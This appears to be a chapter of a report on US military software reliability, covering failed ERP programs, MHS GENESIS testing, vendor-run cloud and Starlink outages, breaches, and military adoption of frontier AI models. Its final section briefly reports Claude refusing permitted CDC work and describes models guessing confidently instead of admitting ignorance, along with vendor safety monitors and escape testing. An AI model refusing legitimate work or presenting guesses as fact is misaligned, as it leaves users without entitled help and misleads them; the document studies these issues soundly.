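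The government began its acceptance test in August 2008 but could not complete it. The Pentagon test office's later entry, also called *Defense Integrated Military Human Resources System (DIMHRS)*, attributes this to defects in the interfaces, the conversion of old data and the system's performance. Interface and data conversion defects are typical problems of fitting a package to an organization, while poor performance could come from the package, the changes to it or the machines it runs on. The deputy secretary of defense then told each service to build its own pay system on the common core, which meant giving up on a single system.

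In 2010 Defense Secretary Robert Gates told senators that "what we've gotten for a half billion dollars is an unpronounceable acronym". The unofficial website Honest MOS puts the cost at over $1 billion, but that figure has weaker support.

The Air Force's Expeditionary Combat Support System (ECSS) was even more ambitious. It was meant to use Oracle's software to replace more than 420 aging systems and serve over 250,000 people. By one Air Force estimate, ECSS had 28 times as many interfaces as any other ERP system, finished or in development. Supplies also had to keep moving during the change, so the Air Force could not switch off the old systems and start again.

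Oracle won the software contract in October 2005, and Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) won the job of integrating it a year later. The plan was to change the software as little as possible and adapt the Air Force's processes to fit. Bliss found that the Air Force never defined its existing processes or the new ones in enough detail, and that it let CSC take the lead in defining requirements. When logistics specialists asked for particular reports and interfaces, managers had no agreed process to hold them to, so it was easier to let CSC write custom code.

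The fixed-price contract made this worse. A fixed price suits a buyer who knows exactly what they want, but here each new request led to another contract change. In effect, the Air Force reimbursed CSC for all its costs without being able to see what they were. The program was supposed to use earned value accounting, which compares what finished work should have cost with what it did cost. Early in the program the two figures were identical in every period, so comparing them could not reveal an overrun.

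The department restructured ECSS in 2009 and 2010, and finally limited it to the first of four parts. That part accounted for $677 million of the $12.3 billion in expected benefits, or about 5 percent, but the program office kept advertising the benefits of all four. The department canceled ECSS in December 2012. By then the Air Force had spent $1 billion on what one senior manager called "negligible" capability, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Report Details Costly, Failed Air Force Logistics Project* (2013).

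### MHS GENESIS in hospitals

These two cancellations are evidence about cost and management, but not about how reliable PeopleSoft or Oracle software is in military use, because that software never took over the services' daily work. MHS GENESIS did, so its test results are much better evidence of reliability.

The department installed the system at four sites in Washington State in 2017. Its main part is Millennium, a commercial package from Cerner, which ran it from a data center in Kansas City. Oracle now owns the product. Federal News Network put the cost of the whole system at $4.3 billion.

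Military testers watched staff at three of the sites do their ordinary work between September and December 2017. A task passed if staff succeeded at it at least 90 percent of the time and nobody filed a serious incident report about it. Of 197 tasks, 110 (56 percent) passed. A task that worked on 85 of 100 attempts would still have failed, so the result does not mean that 44 percent of attempts failed.

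DOT&E's *Military Healthcare System (MHS) GENESIS Initial Operational Test and Evaluation (IOT&E) Report* (2018) found the system "neither operationally effective nor operationally suitable". An effective system lets people do their jobs, and a suitable one is usable and well enough supported to keep running. Pharmacies took 45 minutes or more to fill prescriptions that had previously taken 15 to 20. Logging in could take 20 minutes. Some doctors and nurses saw fewer patients even though they worked overtime.

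Testers then went to the fourth site, Madigan Army Medical Center, in mid-2018, and DOT&E again found the system neither effective nor suitable. DOT&E's *DoD Healthcare Management System Modernization (DHMSM)* gives the results of a third test, at four sites in California and Idaho.

| | Late 2017 | Mid-2018 | Early 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 56% | 45% | 78% |
| New incident reports | 208 | 298 | 202 |
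| High-priority reports | 156 | 254 | About 50 |
| Usability score (acceptable above 70) | 37 | 40 | "Marginal-low" |
| Effective | No | No | For basic work in ordinary clinics |
| Suitable | No | No | No |

The drop in 2018 does not mean the software had got worse. Madigan is a larger hospital and used more of the system's functions. Key functions had improved since the first test, and by 2020 the improvement was clear.

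The figures on reliability are thinner. During the first test, the testers recorded seven outages lasting between two and eight hours each. Staff could not open or update a record in MHS GENESIS without a connection to Kansas City. One outage came from the system's launch at another hospital, and another involved a broken router. The program office supplied no reliability data for that test, and not enough for an independent assessment of the second, although users reported no major outages at Madigan. In 2020 the system was available 89 percent of the time. Over a full week, that would mean about 18 hours out of service:

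11% × 168 hours ≈ 18 hours

Nearly half of the lost time came from failures in DEERS, a separate Pentagon database that shows who is eligible for care. Without those failures, the system would still have been down for nine or ten hours a week. That is poor for a hospital, but Cerner is not solely to blame, since the figure also covers the military's own networks and databases.

Wrong data were probably more dangerous than outages, because a doctor can see that a screen has frozen but cannot tell from a record that an allergy is missing. In 2017 none of the outgoing connections that testers examined fully met the agreed formats, and staff saw discrepancies in patients' dates of birth. In 2020, 13 percent of the data on allergies, immunizations and medications did not transfer correctly from the older systems. These errors resemble the Silent failures in the Ballista tests.

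Security was also slow to improve. In 2018 a team of military hackers successfully attacked the system three times. DOT&E's 2021 review still found that it could not withstand a determined cyberattack, and 72 percent of the staff surveyed rated their training poorly. In 2023 DOT&E noted that the system could not operate when communications were cut.

The department finished installing MHS GENESIS in March 2024. GAO reported that spring that users were happier with it than two years earlier, but less happy than they had been with the old systems. DOT&E was still asking for a new test of the whole system in its review for fiscal year 2024. The 2020 verdict had therefore stood for more than four years while the department installed the software in its remaining hospitals.

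The program's own account of fiscal year 2025 is favorable. DHMS's *FY2025 Year in Review* (2026) lists 46 new capabilities, 21 upgrades, and the first installation of a field version, aboard the hospital ship USNS Mercy. It also reports that 73 percent of military treatment facilities earned an "A" for safety from Leapfrog, an outside rating group. That grade covers everything a hospital does, so it is weak evidence about the software.

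The system had about 191,400 Department of Defense users by December 2025, according to GAO's *Electronic Health Records*. GAO's main criticism was that the agencies sharing the system needed better goals and measures for their joint cybersecurity work. A joint office of the defense and veterans departments coordinates that work, and in May 2026 both of its top posts were vacant. In October, Kime (2026) reported in *Patients struggle to access MHS following changes to login process* that military spouses were having trouble reaching their own and their children's records.

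### Whether the products were at fault

Defenders of these programs mostly blame management and requirements. Bliss makes the best case for this view, pointing out that the Navy introduced an ERP system across its organization while ECSS was failing. The Navy had first used three pilot projects to develop a way of working it could accept. Private companies had struggled too, and business publications in the 1990s called about two-thirds of corporate ERP projects unsuccessful.

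An Air Force review team judged ECSS less harshly, saying that the program "wasn't the failure people think it was" and that much of the work "can be reused". That is hard to accept, since the program spent $1 billion and produced little working software. Some of the trouble also came from the product. The Air Force chose Oracle believing that Oracle's three programs already worked together or could easily be made to, and learned after the award that joining them would take a lot of extra work. Bliss treats this as a lesser problem, but the Air Force discussed ending the contract over it.

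For MHS GENESIS there are some numbers. After the 2018 test, officials sorted 388 open high-priority incident reports by cause:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Users' lack of knowledge | 32% |
| Configuration | 25% |
| Requests for enhancements | 20% |
| Software defects | 10% |
| Policy or process | 4% |
| Other | 8% |

By this count, software defects caused only about 39 of the reports. But the program office and the military's health agency sorted the reports, and both had reasons to prefer other explanations. A request for an enhancement can also mean that the package lacks something a military hospital needs. Civilian hospitals, for example, have little reason to ask Cerner for software that handles medical readiness, meaning whether troops are fit to deploy. In 2020 DOT&E wrote that the commercial software itself needed work in that area and several others.

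Each hospital also had its own way of doing things, which sometimes clashed with the processes built into MHS GENESIS. The department largely made the hospitals adapt, which left it with a product it could still upgrade along with the vendor's other customers. Much of the burden in the early years fell on staff and patients. GovCIO Media's *DOD's Electronic Health Record Genesis Faces 'Manageable' Hiccups* describes a program office that regarded the criticism as part of the plan and expected to finish in 2022. It finished about two years late. By late 2019 it had addressed 79 percent of the 388 reports, according to DOT&E. Independent testers rechecked some of the fixes in 2020 and confirmed 80 percent of those.

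The Department of Veterans Affairs bought the same Oracle product and began using it in October 2020. Five years later, the product had about 13,000 of its planned 350,000 users there. As of August 2026, the department had not fully implemented 14 of the 18 recommendations GAO (2026) had made on matters such as cost estimates, program management and testing. The two departments differ in size and in the systems they are replacing, but they bought the same software, so most of the gap must come from how each introduced it.

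## Cloud and satellite services run by the vendor, 2020 to 2026

The armed forces now depend on services run by vendors for email, data storage and communications in the field. Users can lose such a service when their connection to the vendor fails, as hospitals lost the use of MHS GENESIS whenever their link to Cerner's data center failed. By contrast, the Navy's copies of Windows XP kept working after Microsoft ended support in 2014. *Flank Speed in Review* (Kimener, 2023) reports that the Navy moved over 500,000 people in less than two years to Flank Speed, its name for a cloud version of Microsoft's office programs. Cloud software runs in data centers, and customers reach it over a network.

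A customer who buys a copy of software can decide when to install updates and can keep the old version even if the vendor goes out of business, but a subscriber to a service can do neither. Many products are in between, because they run on the customer's machines but the vendor updates them remotely.

| | Purchased copy | Installed program, updated remotely | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | Customer's computers | Customer's computers | Vendor's computers or satellites |
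| Who decides when it changes | Customer | Mostly the vendor | Vendor |
| If the vendor does nothing | Keeps working, without new patches | Keeps working, with aging protection | Stops |

### Faults that reach every customer at once

CrowdStrike's Falcon, a security program that watches Windows computers for signs of attack, is one of the products in between. On 19 July 2024, the company released an update that crashed about 8.5 million machines. Falcon was written to take 20 items of data, but the update contained 21, according to slides from the Indian Health Service, a federal agency. Falcon read past the end of the memory it was supposed to use, which crashed both Falcon and Windows.

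The Ballista researchers had looked for this kind of mistake in the 1990s. *CrowdStrike blames 'undetected error' for outage that grounded thousands of flights* (Associated Press, 2024) reports that the company blamed the outage on a bug that let the bad data reach customers.

CrowdStrike corrected the update within an hour and a half, according to CHDS's *CrowdStrike Outage*, but technicians had to repair most of the crashed computers by hand. Suppose a base has 2,000 crashed machines and ten technicians, and each repair takes 15 minutes:

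2,000 × 15 minutes ÷ 10 technicians = 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours

The US military seems to have escaped disruption from the CrowdStrike outage. General Charles Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that day that all his reports showed "no impact on DoD operations", according to MeriTalk. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD ‘monitoring’ networks in wake of CrowdStrike outage*, the Navy and Marine Corps had no interruptions to report, while the Army and Air Force had not yet answered. These statements were made on the day of the outage, and the Navy officially refuses to discuss its networks. But Federal News Network's *Though the Defense Department managed to go unscathed through the Crowdstrike outage* later reached the same conclusion.

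It is less clear why the department escaped, since CrowdStrike protects some of its critical systems (Breaking Defense, 2024). The Defense Health Agency said it was unaffected because it did not use the product. Civilian agencies had more trouble. Gulf News mentions brief disruptions to the Treasury's outgoing payments and to tax systems.

Ukraine's army had a worse experience with Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Late on 24 July 2025 the network failed around the world for about two and a half hours, though nobody had jammed or hacked it. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that it was "down across the entire front" (Hunder, 2025, *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications*). Crews flew combat missions without a video feed and used attack drones for reconnaissance. *Starlink back online overnight* (Protz, 2025) quotes a Starlink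 vice president who attributed the outage to the internal software that runs the core network.

A second global Starlink outage, in August, disrupted a US Navy test off California. Two dozen unmanned boats lost contact and drifted for almost an hour, according to Jeans (2026), in *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*. In earlier tests, in April 2025, Starlink struggled to carry enough data to control several boats and flying drones at once, though the Navy's report also faulted two other companies' equipment. In September the service failed again along the Ukrainian front, for about half an hour, according to The Insider's *Starlink outage along front lines disrupts Ukrainian military operations for second time*.

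Those three outages add up to roughly four hours in a quarter of 2,208 hours, so Starlink was available about 99.8 percent of the time. That is far better than MHS GENESIS managed in 2020, but Starlink failed for every unit at the same moment. Suppose an army has one link that is down 0.2 percent of the time. Over a year that comes to about 17.5 hours of silence. With a second link that is just as unreliable but fails independently, both would be down together for about two minutes:

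0.002 × 0.002 × 8,760 hours ≈ 0.035 hours

Two links that share a satellite network or a software supplier do not fail independently, so a second Starlink terminal would not help.

### Break-ins through the vendor

A vendor with access to thousands of customers is also an attractive target. SolarWinds sold a program that federal agencies used to monitor their networks. GAO cites the company's estimate that nearly 18,000 of its customers received a compromised update in 2020. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) attributes the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers then chose a smaller number of valuable targets for espionage and breached the networks of nine federal agencies, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (2022).

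The Conficker infections of 2009 mostly affected organizations that patched late. The SolarWinds attackers got in through the update itself, so installing it promptly exposed customers to an attack they would have avoided by ignoring it. Few customers could have known the update was dangerous, since it came from the company they trusted to supply it.

The 2023 break-in at Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, did not depend on any action by customers. When someone logs in, Microsoft issues a token signed with a secret key, and the mail system accepts any token with a valid signature. A hacking group linked to China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had obtained a key from 2016 and used it to forge tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how tokens were checked let it open company and government mailboxes too. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft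 Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, found that the group could get into essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

The attacker read the mail of 22 organizations and over 500 individuals, including the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. It had been replacing such keys by hand, but stopped altogether that year after the procedure contributed to a major cloud outage. It had no automatic alert for keys that were overdue for replacement, so its attempt to avoid another outage left customers open to this intrusion.

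The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion on 15 June 2023, with the help of an alert the department had written itself. The alert used a log of who had opened which mailbox, which Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive license. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul.

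Microsoft cooperated fully with the Board and investigated 46 hypotheses, but could not find out how the group had got the key. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation, realized soon afterwards that it had no evidence for it, and did not correct the statement until March 2024. Unlike GAO's auditors in the Patriot case, the investigators depended on a vendor that did not know how the failure had happened.

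The third case concerns the vendor's own staff. The Department of Defense requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. For nearly a decade, Microsoft met that rule with "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who maintained Pentagon cloud systems under remote instruction from engineers in China and elsewhere. *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* (Burke, 2025) describes escorts with little coding experience, some paid barely more than the minimum wage. An engineer who helped develop the system admitted that the escorts "would have no idea" if somebody gave them a malicious script with an innocent name.

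Microsoft said it had disclosed the arrangement to the government. But ProPublica, which broke the story, obtained a security plan that the company had given the department, and it did not mention China or foreign engineers. Microsoft stopped using the China-based engineers on the department's cloud in July 2025. In August Hegseth sent the company a formal letter about a "breach of trust" and opened an investigation into whether the engineers had put anything in the code. ProPublica noted that the letter was a mild penalty, since a more serious type of notice can lead to the end of a contract. That December a new law barred anyone based in China or other adversarial countries from the department's cloud systems (Dudley and Burke, 2025, *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*).

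ProPublica found an opening for espionage but no known case of it, so this is weaker evidence of harm than the other two cases. It is still strong evidence about oversight, because for years the department's senior officials did not know how its largest software supplier was meeting the rule about who could access the department's systems.

### Vendors that cut off a customer

Vendors try to prevent faults and break-ins, but they can also deliberately withhold a service because they object to how a customer is using it. The most serious allegation of this kind concerns late September 2022, when Ukraine was trying to retake the region around Kherson. Reuters (2025) reported that Musk told a senior engineer to cut Starlink coverage there and in other areas that Russia had seized, and that staff disabled at least a hundred terminals. According to the report, drones watching Russian forces lost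 their connection, artillery units that used Starlink to aim struggled to hit their targets, and an attempt to surround Russian troops at the town of Beryslav failed.

SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but did not identify any errors, and Musk had written in March 2025 that the company "would never do such a thing". The outage is well supported, since people in the area described it, although one remembered it lasting several hours and another several days. The order to shut off service is less certain because it rests on the accounts of three unnamed people. They said the motive was concern about nuclear retaliation, but they inferred this from what Musk said later. Ukraine eventually took Beryslav and Kherson, so the shutoff at most delayed the advance.

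People often confuse this story with another from the same month, about Crimea. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk described a shutdown there during a planned attack on Russian ships. Musk replied that Crimea had never had coverage and that he had refused a request to provide it, and Isaacson conceded that his account was flawed. A customer can plan around a refusal to extend service much more easily than around a loss of service in the middle of an attack.

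SpaceX has acknowledged a milder restriction. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink with attack drones. Much of the service was donated at the time, and the Pentagon did not sign its own contract for Ukrainian coverage until the middle of that year. A contract gives the customer a promise it can enforce, but the vendor can still turn off the service. In 2025, during a quarrel with President Trump, Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts. He soon withdrew the threat, but according to Reuters, NASA's lawyers felt they had to consider whether it amounted to notice of termination.

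During the Kherson blackout, Ukrainian troops could not tell whether the cause was a technical fault, sabotage or a decision to cut service. Ukrainian officials called the Pentagon in a panic and learned very little. A commander needs to know the cause because a decision to cut service may last longer than a technical fault, which may clear in an hour.

Microsoft's action against an Israeli military unit was slower and more open. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Human Rights Watch (2025) identifies the unit as Unit 8200, part of Israeli military intelligence. Microsoft's contractual usage policy forbids mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees that it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services (*Update on ongoing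 Microsoft review*).

Smith said that Microsoft had examined its own accounts, documents and emails, but not the customer's data. It found support for parts of The Guardian's reporting, including records of Azure storage in the Netherlands. The newspaper had sources that Microsoft could not access without breaking its privacy promises. A vendor that respects its customers' privacy therefore has limited means of checking whether they obey its rules, and might not act until someone else investigates.

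Microsoft's cutoff probably did little to stop the surveillance. According to The Guardian's account on the website of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the article, and it reportedly planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Human Rights Watch and other groups wanted Microsoft to go further. Even if Microsoft was right, the cutoff shows a problem for military planners, because a vendor with bad judgment would have the same power to cut off service.

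### The cost of leaving

Unit 8200 could move quickly partly because recordings are only files. Moving a working system is much harder, as the US Navy found in 2025 when it considered its options for a Microsoft-hosted cloud. The Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which is responsible for the Navy's ships, used the cloud for weapons test data, wargaming and reports on which ships were ready to sail, and fifteen organizations depended on it.

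Engineers had built the system entirely from Microsoft's tools, including its database, its store for encryption keys and its monitoring software. To change provider, the Navy would have had to rebuild it "from the ground up" and then get security approval again, according to NAVSEA's *Justification & Approval for Federal Acquisition Regulation Subpart 16.5 Acquisitions*. The command estimated a delay of at least 36 months, during which it would have to pay for two systems. It gave Microsoft the work without competition, for one year with two one-year options. Even if the Navy used both options and began moving on the first day, the move would finish no earlier than the end of the contract.

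The Navy wrote the document to justify skipping a competition, so it had a reason to make leaving Microsoft sound difficult. But Amazon, Google and Oracle, which would have liked the business, all told NAVSEA that they could not support the whole system as it stood or in the time available. Washington Technology's *Navy awards Microsoft sole-source cloud contract, admits vendor lock-in risk* (2025) notes that the previous contract, from 2021, had gone to a small company after a competition. The Navy still ended up with one possible supplier because the lock-in came from how engineers built the system.

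NAVSEA now intends to package its applications in open containers, which hold everything a program needs and can run on more than one company's cloud. The submarine sonar program did something similar with middleware in the 1990s. Using containers costs more at the start, and developers give up some of the vendor's convenient features. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, think the government should accept such drawbacks and rebuild its own ability to develop and maintain key parts of its AI systems. Under their proposal, it could still buy commercial products.

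### What the military gets in return

The best argument for a vendor-run service is that the vendor can repair it quickly. In early 2021 hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security attacked Exchange mail servers that customers ran themselves. Patches closed the holes, but attackers already inside had often installed tools that let them stay, according to HSToday. Every customer had to patch and clean up its own machines. In 2023 Microsoft canceled a stolen key and the passes derived from it for all its customers at once, by 27 June, 11 days after the State Department reported the breach. The group using the key almost immediately resorted to phishing.

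Central control lets a vendor deliver patches faster, but the vendor still has to write them. In April 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, or nearly eight a day. A manager said the model was finding bugs faster than Microsoft could fix them, according to *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (Dudley, 2026).

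The Navy has had a good experience with Flank Speed, a Microsoft service. The service met all 91 of the Pentagon's target requirements for "zero trust", an approach in which a network checks every request instead of trusting whoever is already inside. PEO Digital, the Navy office in charge, says it met them three years before the deadline. The office was reporting its own success, but a separate Pentagon office sponsored the assessments. Probably few of the Navy's older shore systems could have met that standard so quickly.

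Without Starlink, Ukraine would often have had no connection. A minister asked Musk for help two days after the invasion of February 2022, and Musk announced ten hours later that the service was active. By April 2025 the country had received more than 50,000 terminals. They connected front-line troops with their commanders, carried video from drones and gave officials access to state data that Ukraine had moved to the cloud. Vadym Prystaiko, a former Ukrainian ambassador to Britain, told Reuters that "the whole state was preserved". Starlink's thousands of satellites are harder to jam or attack than the few that older systems use.

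Bryan Clark, a specialist in autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, likewise argues that for the US Navy, a cheap service available everywhere is worth the occasional outage. That seems right for a test off California, where the boats could drift for an hour, but it is less convincing for a battle, and the Navy would have no equal network to switch to. In mid-2025 Starlink had more than 7,900 satellites, while OneWeb, its closest rival, had about 650. Poland, which has paid for about half of Ukraine's Starlink terminals, uses several providers for its own forces despite the expense. Its foreign minister, Radoslaw Sikorski, said that a country wants the best product at the best price in peacetime, but in wartime it wants a second system that works when the first one fails.

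## How general-purpose AI models enter military use and how reliable they are

Most of the AI models that the US armed forces use run in a cloud, as the Navy's email does. Companies developed these frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, for the general public. Each is a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly calculating what is likely to come next. Its behavior depends on its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets by training the model on enormous amounts of text. The same model can summarize a regulation, write code or work as an agent, using other software to carry out a task with little supervision.

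### Adoption since 2024

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Department of Defense gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company, which makes Grok, won contracts with the same ceiling, and Google also received one, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*.

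On 9 December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a platform where its roughly three million service members, civilians and contractors can use commercial models for unclassified work. At first it offered only Google's Gemini. A pop-up on staff computers read "I want YOU to use AI", and Hegseth wrote that he expected every member of the department to log in, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. The department announced in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* that the platform had passed one million users in two months. It had 1.7 million by the end of August 2026, when Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined it.

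It is less clear how much these people use it. In June, The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reported 1.5 million daily users. But James Mazol, a senior research official, said in September that only about half a million people used the platform nearly every day, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. Mazol's figure is more believable, because CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) gives a total of 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users by late May:

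57 million ÷ 1.3 million ≈ 44 prompts per user

That is about two prompts a week since the launch. Two days after Mazol spoke, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported more users in a single week than the 1.7 million people Mazol said had ever used the platform. Mazol was probably repeating the August total.

Officials often compare these numbers with the 80,000 people they say used generative AI before GenAI.mil. That figure seems to leave out most users of NIPRGPT, an earlier in-house tool for unclassified work. SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* puts NIPRGPT's users at about 700,000 and mentions a defense official who thought the tool could do more than the first version of GenAI.mil.

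The department is also moving commercial models onto its classified networks. In *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, it named eight companies that will supply them: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Several are better known for chips or cloud computing than for models. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in May that some of the eight were still finalizing their contracts.

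Anthropic is missing from the list because of a dispute over its usage policy. An appeals court upheld the exclusion in September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Before the dispute, the department had used only Claude for this work. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said relying on one model was a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any model might fall behind its rivals. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September.

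### What a military version changes

In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Military and intelligence staff would run into refusals far more often, since much of their work resembles what a vendor tries to stop the public from doing.

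Since March 2025 the Department of Defense has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The court's order explains how Claude Gov's safeguards differ from those of civilian Claude. Anthropic trains the civilian model to follow human values and intentions, monitors its use in real time, and binds customers to a usage policy. The civilian monitor can sometimes intervene when it detects harmful activity, but on Claude Gov it only records a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic cannot see. The military usage policy was also looser, allowing customers to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations.

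Anthropic cannot directly see how the department uses Claude Gov. This protects secrets, but it also means the company will not learn about the model's mistakes unless someone in the department reports them. SpaceX, by contrast, could see for itself when Starlink failed.

ChatGPT Mil, the version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, differs from the civilian product mainly in where it runs. A defense official told Nextgov that engineers had built it in an environment separate from the commercial model (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). OpenAI says in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that the Department of War's data stay in the government environment and that it does not use them to train its public models. Users get much the same features as civilians, such as chat, file uploads and custom assistants, and the department advertises "a familiar commercial experience".

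Anthropic has also claimed that Claude Gov is better at understanding intelligence documents and important foreign languages. But a military version produces its answers the same way as the civilian model and has the same basic weaknesses. In the Anthropic case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. Civilian experience is a good guide to how the unchanged parts of a military version will perform, but a poor guide to the safeguards the vendor changed.

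### How a model gets onto a military network

The cloud that hosts the model needs authorization before anyone can use it. FedRAMP, a government-wide program, checks the cloud's security controls, and the department then assigns an impact level that limits how sensitive the cloud's data may be.

| Impact level | Most sensitive data allowed |
|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | Controlled unclassified information, such as personnel or contract files |
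| 6 | Secret |
| 7 (an informal term) | Above secret |

Claude received FedRAMP "High" authorization and Defense Department Impact Level 4 and 5 authorization in June 2025. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that all three models have Level 5 authorization on GenAI.mil. A company also needs a facility security clearance to support classified projects, and Anthropic's took 18 months.

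Security testing comes next. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's networks, builds the environment for the model. A former defense official told Nextgov that this involves finding the computing power, tracking users and their security conditions, and compiling the data the model will draw on. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. For ChatGPT Mil, the whole process lasted from February to the end of August 2026, almost two months longer than OpenAI had expected in June.

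The cloud provider and the department then evaluate the model before releasing it to users. Anthropic said in court filings that it could not put a new version of Claude on the department's systems without approval from both.

The authorization and the security tests cover whether data can leak and whether intruders can get in. A model could pass them and still answer one in ten questions wrong. Any accuracy testing would have to happen in the final evaluation. In its announcements about GenAI.mil, the department gives impact levels and user counts but no error rates.

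DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, has the most experience in finding out whether a system works for its users. It rated MHS GENESIS unsuitable three times. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46: 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. He considered much of its work redundant and expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year. The services still have their own testers, but those testers answer to the leaders who want the product. GenAI.mil launched seven months after the cut.

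GAO found that the Department of Defense and three other agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from buying AI, such as which testing requirements to put in a contract, because their policies did not require it. Officials at the agencies GAO reviewed told interviewers that early testing and continuous evaluation were a challenge.

### Why a model's errors differ from a software bug

Engineers could identify the cause of most of the earlier failures. The Yorktown's control program did not check one data field, and the Patriot's clock lost a fraction of a second on each tick. A programmer could fix either fault without changing the rest of the program. When a language model gives the wrong range for a missile, there is no line of code to correct. The same billions of weights also produce its right answers, and nobody can yet read them the way GAO's auditors read the Patriot's program.

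A model's answers also vary with the wording of the question. If a supply officer asks how long a battalion's fuel will last and a colleague asks when the battalion will run out, the model may work through these equivalent questions differently and arrive at different dates. It may also give two answers to the same question, because most systems choose each word partly at random from the likely ones. The Ballista researchers could usually reproduce a crash by repeating the exact input, but repeating a prompt often does not reproduce a language model's error.

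Models also guess when they don't know an answer, and their guesses read as fluently as facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues attribute the guessing partly to how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20 percent chance of being right averages 0.2 points by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know", so training for high scores rewards guessing.

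A confident wrong answer is a Silent failure on the CRASH scale. A protective wrapper can check that the model returned a date when the user asked for one, but it would need another source for the correct date to detect a wrong one.

### Tests of reliability

The AA-Omniscience test, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer. The score is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. This is not an overall error rate, because it excludes the questions the model got right.

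Suppose two models each get 600 out of 1,000 questions right. On the other 400, one guesses 60 percent of the time and the other 5 percent:

400 × 60% = 240 wrong answers

400 × 5% = 20 wrong answers

Both models would give a user the same number of right answers, but the user could trust the second model's answers far more. The firm tests civilian models, which may differ from the versions on GenAI.mil. In *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), the department says that Gemini on GenAI.mil checks its answers against Google Search and that this "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations". Searching probably helps with public facts, though the department gave no figures, and it will not help with facts that are not on the web.

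This kind of difference matters because the department seems to judge models partly by what users like. Michael told reporters that users of Maven, Palantir's military data and targeting system, liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Users can easily judge a model's speed and style, but a wrong answer that looks right will not make them like the model less.

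Agents need another kind of testing, because an error in one step can spoil all the later ones. By April 2026, GenAI.mil users had created about 100,000 agents, according to Harper. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents based on 14 models. They ran the same tasks repeatedly, reworded the instructions and introduced faults into the tools. They measured whether the agents gave consistent results, coped with the changes, failed in predictable ways and avoided severe errors. Reliability had improved only a little, although newer models were much more capable.

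An average success rate hides this. Suppose two agents each succeed 90 percent of the time. One always fails on the same tenth of tasks, so its users can learn to do those by hand. The other has a 10 percent chance of failing on any task, and the chance that it gets one task right five times running is:

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

The models in the study date from before the spring of 2026, and current ones may be steadier.

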